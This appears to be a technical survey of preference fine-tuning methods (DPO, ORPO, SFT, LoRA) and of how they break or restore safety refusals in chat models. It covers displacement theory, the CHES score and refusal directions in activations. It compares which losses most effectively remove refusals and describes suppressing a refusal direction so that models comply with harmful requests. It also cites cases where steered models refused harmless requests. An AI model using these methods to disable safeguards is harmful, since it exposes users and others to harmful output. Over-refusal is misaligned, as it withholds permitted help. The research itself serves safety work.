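The factor of 20 comes partly from the choice of units. The two slopes are equal and opposite when measured in log-probabilities. The slope in x₁ also always pushes x₁ up, so this analysis can explain why good answers gain probability slowly but not why they lose it. Feng and colleagues assume that x₁ rises during training and ran no experiments to check.

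A more recent result shows that the DPO loss does not rule out a fall. DPO was designed to solve a problem that rewards the model for good answers and penalizes it for diverging from the reference, with the penalty covering all possible answers. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also solves a version in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. In every optimal solution of that version, both answers in a pair have at most 1/e, or about 37 percent, of their reference probability. The proof assumes that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, which is easy to satisfy when the dataset has two answers per question.

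We can't tell from this which solution training will reach, and it applies equally to breaking refusals and restoring them. Pipano and colleagues also propose a replacement loss, SquaredPO, which in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls. When they trained Llama 3 8B to summarize Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

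The preferred answer's probability can fall only if the answers are linked, so that changing one affects the others. Razin and colleagues found such a link in the last step of a language model. At each position, the model summarizes the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with h. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Moving h to change one token's score changes the other tokens' scores too.

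They tested this in a very simple setting. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and the answer was a single token. After one round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Preferred token's probability | Opposite or different tokens that gained |
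|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the rows with a blank, the probability shifted mainly to other spellings of the preferred token, such as "yes" with a space before it, which did no harm. The harmful shifts came from pairs with similar meanings. Displacement also occurred without the round of SFT and with IPO, a related preference loss. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to large datasets, long answers or too little model capacity, but none of these can be necessary if it happens to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one token.

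Razin and colleagues' theorem for this case gives the rate at which the preferred token's log-probability changes. Write w₊ and w₋ for the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and p₊ and p₋ for their probabilities. The rate is a positive weight times

m − (1 − p₊ + p₋)(w₊ · w₋) − Σ p_z (w_z · (w₊ − w₋)),

where the sum runs over all other tokens z and

m = (1 − p₊)‖w₊‖² + p₋‖w₋‖² + (1 − p₊ + p₋)‖h‖².

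The quantity m is never negative, so it pushes the preferred token's probability up. The product w₊ · w₋ pushes that probability down when the two tokens have similar vectors, and the sum pushes it down when the vectors of already likely tokens point in the direction w₊ − w₋. A companion theorem shows which tokens gain. Each other token's log-probability changes by an amount proportional to w_z · (w₊ − w₋), plus a term that is the same for all of them.

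Suppose, in a toy example with invented vectors, that No, Never and Yes are the only tokens, the hidden state starts at (0, 1), and training changes only the hidden state. All three tokens start with the same score. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state in the direction of No's vector minus Never's, which is (−1, 1) − (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0). The table shows one full step in that direction.

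| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

"No" now leads "Never" by 0.25, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained the most. The subtraction removes nearly everything that "No" and "Never" have in common. The remainder points away from "Never" and therefore towards "Yes".

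At the first instant, the theorem gives 2.42 − 2.5 − 0.17 = −0.25, which has the same sign. This sum leaves out the ‖h‖² part of m, which comes from training the token vectors. Including it would add 1, and No would at first gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the token vectors and leaves the hidden state fixed, the preferred token cannot lose probability in this setting, so displacement depends on the hidden state changing.

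The vectors in real models have a similar geometry. In Gemma 2B, the difference between the vectors for No and Never has a length of 0.16 along No's vector and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training the model to prefer No to Never therefore moves the hidden state mostly in directions that barely change No's logit.

### Whole answers and the CHES score

For answers longer than one token, Razin and colleagues' theorem keeps the terms above for the first token and adds dot products between hidden states. These products pair each hidden state along the preferred answer with each one along the dispreferred answer, and with the others along the preferred answer. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions.

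These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, so they set all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖².

S₊ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S₋ is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and displacement should be greater. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

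The theorem is a considerable simplification because it describes the change at one instant and treats every hidden state as freely adjustable, although in a real network the same layers produce all of them. The CHES score still predicted displacement very well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained three models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher the group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden states predicted displacement.

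The score also depends on the length of the answers. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the dot products between hidden states of different answers were positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred answer tends to raise the score. For work on refusals, Razin and colleagues therefore used a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens in the answer.

### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

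In the most relevant experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make chat models refuse more often. They started with the chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two answers to every harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and when both answers had the same label, the preferred one was whichever a general reward model scored higher for quality.

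After DPO, Llama refused 33.4 percent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 percent, and Gemma refused 54.8 percent, down from 80.5 percent. Refusals of held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The training was not meant to make the models more helpful, so this was not a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. In one of these pairs, two brief refusals to promote a pyramid scheme differed only in wording, and after training the model wrote the promotional email. This looks like the No and Never example, with compliance in place of Yes. When Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as they had with the full dataset. The same happened with pairs of two complying answers.

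DPO can evidently damage refusals more when it is meant to strengthen them than when it is meant to break them. Llama 3's refusal rate fell by 41 percentage points here, whereas training Llama 3.1 to comply raised its unsafety score by only 6 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The two changes are not directly comparable, because the models, questions and judges were different and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. But the contrast suggests that the choice of pairs can matter more than which answer in each pair is labeled preferred.

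### Filtering, imitation and more distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, adding an SFT term to the loss, and replacing the pairs with "gold" ones. Human raters had labelled the gold answers, which came from a range of other models. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred answers, in nats.

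| Training | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

All three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. With filtering, the preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability, while the SFT term made them more likely, as intended. Filtering nevertheless raised the refusal rate more. The size of the displacement is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave, and where the probability goes matters more.

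Filtering presumably worked by changing where the lost probability went. Pairs of two refusals or two complying answers tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, so removing high-scoring pairs left data that mostly set refusing against complying. If a particular refusal then loses probability to other refusals, the displacement is harmless. Keeping only mixed pairs might work as well as filtering by CHES score, but the score doesn't require anyone to label the answers. Filtering also has to be strict. Razin and colleagues could keep up to 15 percent of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped when they kept more.

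The SFT term has a simple effect in the theory. If its strength is λ, it adds

λ × ‖gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability‖²

to the rate at which that log-probability changes. This is never negative, so a large enough λ overcomes displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in preferred answers in its own training runs. It did not test the same loss without the term, so it can't show how much displacement there would otherwise have been.

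There may be a way to keep some of the information lost by discarding 95 percent of a dataset. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs of similar answers as noisy comparisons that help estimate an underlying objective. Its method does not directly widen the gap between the answers in a pair, so it avoids the step that causes problems in DPO.

### The squeezing effect

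Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the lost probability differently. They ask how one training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. To a first approximation, the change is the product of three factors: the model's current probabilities, a measure of how similar the two examples are to the model, and the push from the loss. SFT only pushes up the probability of its training answers, but DPO also pushes down on the dispreferred answer, and they attribute the lost probability to this downward push.

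Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes down only the least likely one. Lowering its log-probability by gradient descent reduces its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the scores change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses about half its probability although its score rose. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Probability moves to whichever token was already most likely, and the effect is strongest when the dispreferred answer was unlikely to begin with.

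Ren and Sutherland found this pattern in small Pythia and Qwen models. During DPO, the preferred answer, the dispreferred answer and every variant they tracked lost probability. To find out where the probability went, they followed the preferred answer token by token and recorded the model's top choice at each position. The total log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, so the model became much more confident in its predictions. The top choices don't necessarily form a sentence, because the model predicted each one from the preceding text of the preferred answer, not from its earlier top choices.

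Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't fully explain displacement, because DPO also pushes the preferred token up, and in Ren and Sutherland's simple setting the side effects of the two pushes cancel exactly. If the middle token in the example is the preferred one, its score rises by 1, the unlikely token's score falls by 1 and the top token's score stays the same, so the preferred token's probability rises from 0.09 to 0.21. The objection is correct for single tokens with a fixed hidden state. In longer answers, the two pushes act on different texts after the first word that differs, so they need not cancel, and Ren and Sutherland say that what happens in full is more complicated than their simple case.

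Several later papers build on the squeezing account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to downward pushes that make the model's errors grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and it recommends an optimizer that favors flatter regions. It treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon, which Razin and colleagues' proof makes doubtful. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the dispreferred answer is an "easy negative", one to which the model already assigns low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains on the model's own answers, and derives a score that identifies damaging tokens before each update.

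Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both answers before DPO, so that the dispreferred answer is no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push it down. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a normally trained model 69 percent of the time, and Claude preferred them 60 percent of the time. When the aim is to restore refusals, breaking them may already have had the same effect as this extra SFT, because it makes harmful answers more likely.

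### What displacement predicts for breaking and restoring

Razin and colleagues found lower CHES scores for mixed pairs, like those used to break refusals, so DPO should be able to raise the probability of the complying answers easily. In the public pairs used to restore refusals, both answers may engage with the question, which could make them more like the same-type pairs that reduced refusals. If so, DPO should break refusals well but restore them poorly.

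Interference between pairs supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update on one pair also affects similar answers in other pairs, and suggests that this is a cause of displacement. In the breaking data, refusals are always dispreferred, so these side effects mostly reinforce one another. By contrast, in a public dataset, an answer preferred for one question may resemble an answer dispreferred for another.

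Length would favour breaking even if both directions used the same pairs with the labels swapped. Suppose all hidden states have the same positive dot product c with each other. If the preferred answer has n₊ tokens and the dispreferred one n₋, then

CHES = c × n₊ × (n₋ − n₊).

If the refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 300, the score is +5,600c when the refusal is preferred and −84,000c when the harmful answer is preferred. The actual asymmetry is probably smaller, because a coefficient in the theorem is close to zero wherever the model assigns the next token a probability near 1, as it often does in the middle of a long answer. The length-normalized score would be zero in both cases.

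Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. DPO was weak at breaking refusals and was the strongest method for restoring them. The theory may not apply to their experiments, because they trained adapters, which often leave the token vectors fixed, and the dot products behind the CHES score appear in the theorem only because those vectors are trained. Displacement could still occur, since all positions share the layers that produce the hidden states, but the score might predict it less well.

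The two responses in each restoring pair may also differ more than they seem to. No published study appears to give CHES scores for the safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf samples. The responses in Razin and colleagues' damaging pairs came from the model being trained, which tended to produce two similar refusals. The restoring pairs, like the gold pairs, came from other sources, and the gold pairs caused no displacement. If safe-rlhf resembles the gold pairs more closely than hh-rlhf does, that would also help explain why DPO restored refusals better with safe-rlhf.

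Another possibility is that displacement occurred and helped. Suppose the toy vectors now represent a very harmful answer (1.5, 1), a milder one that still complies (1, 1), and a refusal (−1, 1). Training the model to prefer the milder answer moves the hidden state by (−0.5, 0). The very harmful answer's score falls by 0.75 and the milder one's by 0.5, while the refusal's rises by 0.5. Training on two answers that both comply therefore makes the model more likely to refuse, which is the reverse of the No and Never example.

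This would explain why DPO with safe-rlhf left some broken versions of Llama 3.1 safer than the original model, while ORPO and LoRA, which imitate the preferred answers, did not. A method that only widens the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers can make a model safer than the preferred answers themselves. Displacement might also explain why DPO failed on the version that LoRA had broken. That model's general ability dropped, so the training did change it, but the displaced probability may have gone to other complying answers.

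Refusals became rarer when Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs in which both answers complied, which is some evidence against this idea. But a general reward model had chosen the preferred answer in those pairs, probably for its quality. The difference between a better and a worse answer needn't point towards refusal, while the difference between a less harmful and a more harmful one might. The low unsafety scores are also weak support for the idea, because nonsense counts as safe just as a refusal does.

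Helpful displacement explains why DPO is good at restoring refusals, but not why it is weak at breaking them. Squeezing may explain the weakness. If DPO lowers the probability of one refusal in a model that strongly favours refusing, the most likely remaining answer is probably another refusal, which will gain the lost probability. The same effect would protect a model that is still mostly intact. With safe-rlhf, DPO did lower the unsafety score of four of the five mostly intact versions of Gemma 2.

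Razin and colleagues' theorem suggests instead that when DPO is used to break refusals, other refusals should lose probability along with the dispreferred answer, because they resemble it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, measured the total probability that a model gives to a fixed set of refusals. During SFT on refusals to harmful prompts, this total also rose for ordinary prompts, to about 10 percent in the early and middle phases. Tracking it during DPO would show whether refusals lose probability together or replace one another when training is meant to break them, and whether they gain the displaced probability when training is meant to restore them.

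## Why ORPO's imitation term may matter for breaking

Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's success at breaking refusals to its loss having both a preference term and an imitation term. In their view, a preference term can make refusals less likely, but only an imitation term trains the model on what to say instead. DPO has only a preference term, and SFT has only an imitation term. They add that the breaking data suits ORPO's combination because the refusals in it follow a template, which gives the preference term a fixed pattern to make less likely.

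The results support half of this account. Imitation was enough to break three of the four models, and on those three a preference term added nothing. The evidence for combining imitation with a preference term comes only from Gemma 2, where other differences between the training runs may explain part of ORPO's lead.

### What each term does

*ORPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, defines the loss for a pair as

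−log P₊ + λ × (−log σ(z)), with z = log(P₊/(1 − P₊)) − log(P₋/(1 − P₋)),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. The first part is the SFT loss. The second falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the dispreferred one, and λ sets its strength. According to *ORPO-Distill* (2025), which applies the method to training small models on reasoning, ORPO's inventors regard a λ of 0.1 as a slight nudge and a λ of 1 as strong adaptation. Zhang and colleagues do not give their value. If it was 0.1, their ORPO runs were mostly SFT.

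They also write that DPO lacks token-level guidance, which is too strong a claim. DPO's gradient contains the same upward push on the preferred answer as SFT's, multiplied by β and the pair's weight. At the word where a model starts to refuse or comply, the two losses can push in nearly the same direction. Suppose a model is very likely to refuse, giving a probability of 0.95 to the first word of a refusal, 0.04 to a hedging word and 0.01 to the first word of a complying answer. The table shows how each loss moves the scores of these words, before any scaling.

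| First word | Probability | Change under SFT | Change under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | 0.01 | +0.99 | +1 |
| Hedging | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Refusing | 0.95 | −0.95 | −1 |

SFT has no preference term, but it still lowers the probability of the refusal here because probabilities sum to one. DPO also raises the probability of the complying word, even though it has no imitation term.

SFT has a separate error for every word, so it keeps training the first word until the model predicts it confidently. DPO applies one weight to the whole pair, and small gains on later words can shrink that weight to near zero while the opening barely changes. ORPO's imitation term keeps the word-by-word errors. On this reading, Zhang and colleagues' explanation is closely related to the fading signal in DPO, and the imitation term helps because it doesn't fade as the margin grows.

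A push that doesn't fade could also change a model more in general. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares six preference methods, provides limited evidence of this. On Llama 3.2 3B, ORPO cut the average score over eight kinds of task from 6.33 to 2.12, while it was 6.45 after DPO. The effect is far from general, since the two methods had identical averages on another small model, SmolLM 3B. Zhang and colleagues' ORPO runs also did little damage to general ability.

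### Reading Gemma 2's layers as words

Zhang and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from applying the logit lens to versions of Gemma 2 on a single harmful question about violence. This technique converts the hidden state into word probabilities at every layer instead of only the last, which shows which words would be most likely if the model stopped there.

In the original model, words of apology appeared consistently from layer 27 to layer 42, the last layer. LoRA largely preserved this pattern. After DPO, words such as "not" and "sure" replaced the apologies, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as hesitation. After ORPO, words about carrying out the harmful act appeared from layer 30 onwards. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "a complete overwriting of the safety guardrails". They attribute the suppressed apologies to the preference term and the harmful words to the imitation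 term.

They were right to look at the late layers, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logit lens as highly informative in the final third of a model and often gibberish in early layers. But the closer a layer is to the output, the less the lens can add to what the output already shows. At the last layer it gives the model's actual prediction, and *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers converge on the final answer. So whichever loss a model was trained with, its late layers will tend to show apologies if it refuses and harmful content if it complies. After LoRA training, Gemma 2's layers looked like the original's, which is unsurprising because LoRA had barely raised its unsafety score.

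Comparing the methods on Llama 3.1, which LoRA and ORPO both broke, would reveal more about the losses. If apologies still appeared in the middle layers after LoRA but not after ORPO, that would be evidence that the two methods break a model differently. Zhang and colleagues plot the layers of all four models but discuss only Gemma 2.

The DPO reading is ambiguous too. "Not" and "sure" suggest hesitation if they belong together, but chat models also often begin complying answers with "sure". And in the one-word example above, DPO never changes the hedging word's score, so the hedge could not overtake both alternatives. If DPO did make Gemma 2 hesitate, the cause must be effects between words, such as those that cause likelihood displacement.

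Finding a word in a layer with the logit lens also does not show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes this point about the family of methods that includes the logit lens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) measured a mismatch between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses, in image models that count objects. Researchers could read the count accurately from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing parts that revealed little about the count did change the answer.

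The lens is also biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gives some words more probability than the model's final layer does. This is less of a concern here because Zhang and colleagues compared versions of one model, which should share much of the bias.

Establishing "complete overwriting" would require an experiment that changes the hidden states and observes what the model does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, did this with six chat models that they had broken using SFT. They copied the original model's hidden state into one layer of the broken model at every step of an answer. From a certain depth onwards, this restored refusals even though the layers above kept all their changes from training, so those layers could evidently still produce refusals. The experiment did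 not include ORPO or Gemma 2 9B, so ORPO may do something more drastic, but examining one prompt with the logit lens can't establish that.

### Whether uniform answers are easier to imitate

If breaking works by imitation, training answers that resemble one another should be easier to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tested this by converting the answers in their breaking dataset into vectors with an embedding model and averaging the cosine similarity within each of the 13 categories. Malware answers were the most uniform, with an average similarity of 0.795, and legal opinion answers were among the least uniform, at 0.636. They report a positive correlation between uniformity and vulnerability but give no coefficient.

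The test set includes only ten of the categories. It omits economic harm, which the paper cites as an example of low uniformity, so that category's vulnerability is unknown. The next table ranks the ten by uniformity and marks those the paper names as most vulnerable or most robust after breaking.

| Category | Similarity | After breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.795 | Vulnerable |
| Hate speech | 0.736 | |
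| Privacy | 0.725 | |
| Fraud | 0.702 | Vulnerable |
| Pornography | 0.685 | |
| Financial advice | 0.681 | |
| Physical harm | 0.670 | Vulnerable |
| Illegal activity | 0.660 | Vulnerable |
| Health consultation | 0.651 | Robust |
| Legal opinion | 0.636 | Robust |

The two robust categories are the least uniform, as the hypothesis predicts. The rest of the ranking fits the hypothesis poorly. Hate speech and privacy are the second and third most uniform categories but are not on the vulnerable list, and two of the four vulnerable categories are in the lower half of the ranking.

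Unlike the other categories, law and health include many questions that a model can answer fully without saying anything a judge would call unsafe. This alone could produce the low scores in both, even if uniformity had no effect. Without these two categories, little of the correlation would remain.

We could learn little about the choice of loss from even a solid correlation unless it differed between losses. Uniformity should matter most for SFT and ORPO, which train the model to imitate the answers word by word, and less for DPO. The paper does not break the analysis down by method.

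### The averages without Gemma 2

ORPO had a higher average than full-parameter SFT, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that ORPO's combined loss is the key factor. But that lead comes from Gemma 2. Full SFT beat ORPO on Mistral and GLM-4 and trailed it by only 0.02 on Llama 3.1.

Separating Gemma 2 from the other models gives a rough test of what each term contributes.

| Training | Imitation term | Preference term | Average of the other three | Gemma 2 |
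|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0.377 | 0.022 |
| DPO | No | Yes | 0.479 | 0.226 |
| LoRA | Yes | No | 0.757 | 0.089 |
| Full SFT | Yes | No | 0.777 | 0.513 |
| ORPO | Yes | Yes | 0.741 | 0.796 |

On the other three models, imitation through a LoRA adapter raised the average by 0.38 and DPO raised it by 0.10. ORPO, which combines an imitation term with a preference term, raised it by 0.36. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that LoRA and QLoRA perform about as well as ORPO without Gemma 2, though their main text still ranks ORPO first.

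A ceiling on the scores could be hiding a benefit of the preference term, but probably not on GLM-4, where ORPO scored 0.690, well below LoRA's 0.754 and full SFT's 0.801.

Gemma 2 shows a different pattern. LoRA raised its score by 0.07 and DPO by 0.20, while ORPO raised it by 0.77, almost three times as much as the other two combined. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts this for a model that refuses firmly. In their account, the preference term weakens the refusals and the imitation term supplies an alternative, but each has little effect without the other.

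The results on the second breaking dataset are similar. ORPO averages 0.61 across the four models, including 0.54 on Gemma 2, so its average on the other three is about 0.63. LoRA averages 0.48, but the paper doesn't give its score on Gemma 2. If that score was between 0.02 and 0.11, the range for all the adapter methods with the SFT loss on the first dataset, LoRA averaged between 0.60 and 0.63 on the other three models. Without Gemma 2, ORPO's lead would then shrink from 0.13 to about 0.03 or less.

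DPO is also an imperfect substitute for ORPO's preference term, because DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model and ORPO does not. Nobody appears to have trained these models with the odds-ratio term alone.

### Why Gemma 2 might differ

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training data differed, but they could not check because developers don't publish this data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) offers some support. In its experiments, which included Gemma 2 9B, refusals lasted longer when the safety data was less similar to the data used for later fine-tuning. If Google DeepMind's safety data had little in common with the 390 breaking questions, that could explain why SFT failed, but not why ORPO succeeded with the same questions.

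Gemma 2 2B does not share this resistance. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), it lost most of its refusals after LoRA training on a handful of harmful examples. In *No, of Course I Can!* (2025), Gemma 2 9B withstood plain SFT on a small set of harmful examples but not on a much larger one, so imitation alone can break it. If the preference term helps, it probably reduces the amount of data required.

When refusals follow a template, lowering the probability of one should lower the probability of similar ones too, while learning to imitate one complying answer may carry over only weakly to other questions. The effect should be largest in a model that refuses almost everything. This would explain why Gemma 2 is the only model on which DPO did better than LoRA.

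Another possible explanation for that last result is that the SFT adapters reached less of the network. Zhang and colleagues trained them with one software library, peft, and the DPO and ORPO adapters with another, AutoTrain, following the default settings of both. Hugging Face's *LLM Fine Tuning Parameters* says that AutoTrain puts adapters on all linear layers by default. For common models such as Gemma and Llama, peft instead has preset targets, and Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives two of the projections inside the attention layers as its example. Zhang and colleagues call the LoRA configurations identical, but they list only the rank and a few other settings, not the layers.

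The difference could matter a lot. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone learned significantly worse than adapters on the other large layers, even with the same number of trainable weights. Adapters that covered all layers matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. By that standard, 390 examples should have given LoRA and full SFT similar results on Gemma 2. But full SFT scored far higher with the same loss and data, so something other than the loss must have held the LoRA run back.

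The full SFT run may also have been at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. Zhang and colleagues give a single rate for all their SFT methods and none specifically for full SFT. If they used the same rate for both full and LoRA SFT, at least one of the two runs was probably far from its best setting, and the gap between full SFT and ORPO is weaker evidence about the loss than it seems.

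The ORPO and DPO runs used the same library and learning rate, so ORPO's large lead over DPO is still good evidence that the imitation term matters on Gemma 2. The preference term's contribution is less certain, because the evidence for it comes from comparing runs across the two libraries. Setting λ to zero in the ORPO run would turn it into SFT and leave everything else unchanged. If Gemma 2 then kept refusing, Zhang and colleagues would be right to credit the preference term.

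## How refusal is represented inside the model

The asymmetry could come from the model as well as from the loss functions discussed so far. If refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), training can break refusals by weakening those directions for every prompt. Restoring refusals could be harder, because the model has to recognise harmful requests and refuse only those.

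There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. The second half is doubtful, because models still seem to recognise harm after their refusals are broken, and one team restored refusals with a single training example. The argument also applies equally to every loss, so it doesn't by itself explain why ORPO was better at breaking refusals and DPO was better at restoring them.

A toy example shows why refusals would be hard to restore. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along one direction exceeds 4. The table gives invented values for a harmful and a harmless prompt, before and after a crude repair that adds 4 to this activation for every prompt.

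| Model | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Harmful, after repair | Harmless, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 1 | | |
| Broken by an equal shift | 3 | −2 | 7 | 2 |
| Broken by losing the distinction | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Before the repair, both broken models answer every request. The repair works perfectly on the model whose values had all shifted down together. The model that had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts refuses everything after the repair, and it would have to relearn which prompts are harmful. If this is why restoring refusals is harder than breaking them, Zhang and colleagues' tests would not have shown it, because they were not designed to detect indiscriminate refusal.

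### Measuring the refusal direction

The idea of a refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer, and for each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, they computed

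refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

Averaging cancels most of the differences between individual prompts, such as topic, and leaves the differences between the two groups. The researchers then kept the candidate that most influenced refusal in a separate set of prompts.

Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. Both results support this part of the geometric argument, although they come from changing activations directly and not from training.

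Safety training for the Llama and Gemma models included preference optimization, while the Qwen and Yi models had only fine-tuning. All 13 models had a refusal direction, so it isn't a by-product of one family of losses.

### One direction or several

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes refusal as a cone, which is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights. It also reports several directions that influence refusal independently, meaning that changing the activations along one barely affects the others. Each additional direction had less influence than those before it, possibly because a model has only a few such mechanisms or because the search became harder as constraints were added.

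If refusal has several independent mechanisms, training that weakens only one would leave the others working, so breaking refusal would take a larger change than if it depended on a single direction. Models that refuse firmly, such as Gemma 2 9B, might have more of these mechanisms than other models do, but no published study appears to have made that comparison.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals based on safety or content policy had similar directions, while refusals because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear had different ones. Adding any of these directions led to much the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core set of features, while other features mainly affect the refusal's style. For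 the safety refusals that matter here, a single direction is probably a fair approximation of how to turn refusal up or down, but not of everything that produces refusal.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues' measurement mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the prompts in one group were both harmful and refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by adding harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The model's hidden states grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later.

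Researchers found a harmfulness direction as well as a refusal direction, and adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To show that the two differ, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

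The first result is more convincing. The second doesn't show that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same, because a push towards refusal would favour "No" whatever that assessment was. In an online discussion of the work, the researchers said that the refusal direction seems mostly to trigger the tokens that models learn to refuse with. They said it's an open question whether models represent declining to answer as a more general idea.

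Their most important finding for restoring refusals is that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the internal signal of harmfulness. A detector based on this signal still worked after the fine-tuning. Models broken this way resemble the toy model that had shifted without losing the distinction. Restoring their refusals only requires reconnecting the signal to refusal, not teaching them again what is harmful.

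Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. They suggest this could explain why training on unsafe answers in one area can weaken safety in many others. A shared refusal direction should also help when training restores refusals, since strengthening it would affect every category the model still recognises as harmful.

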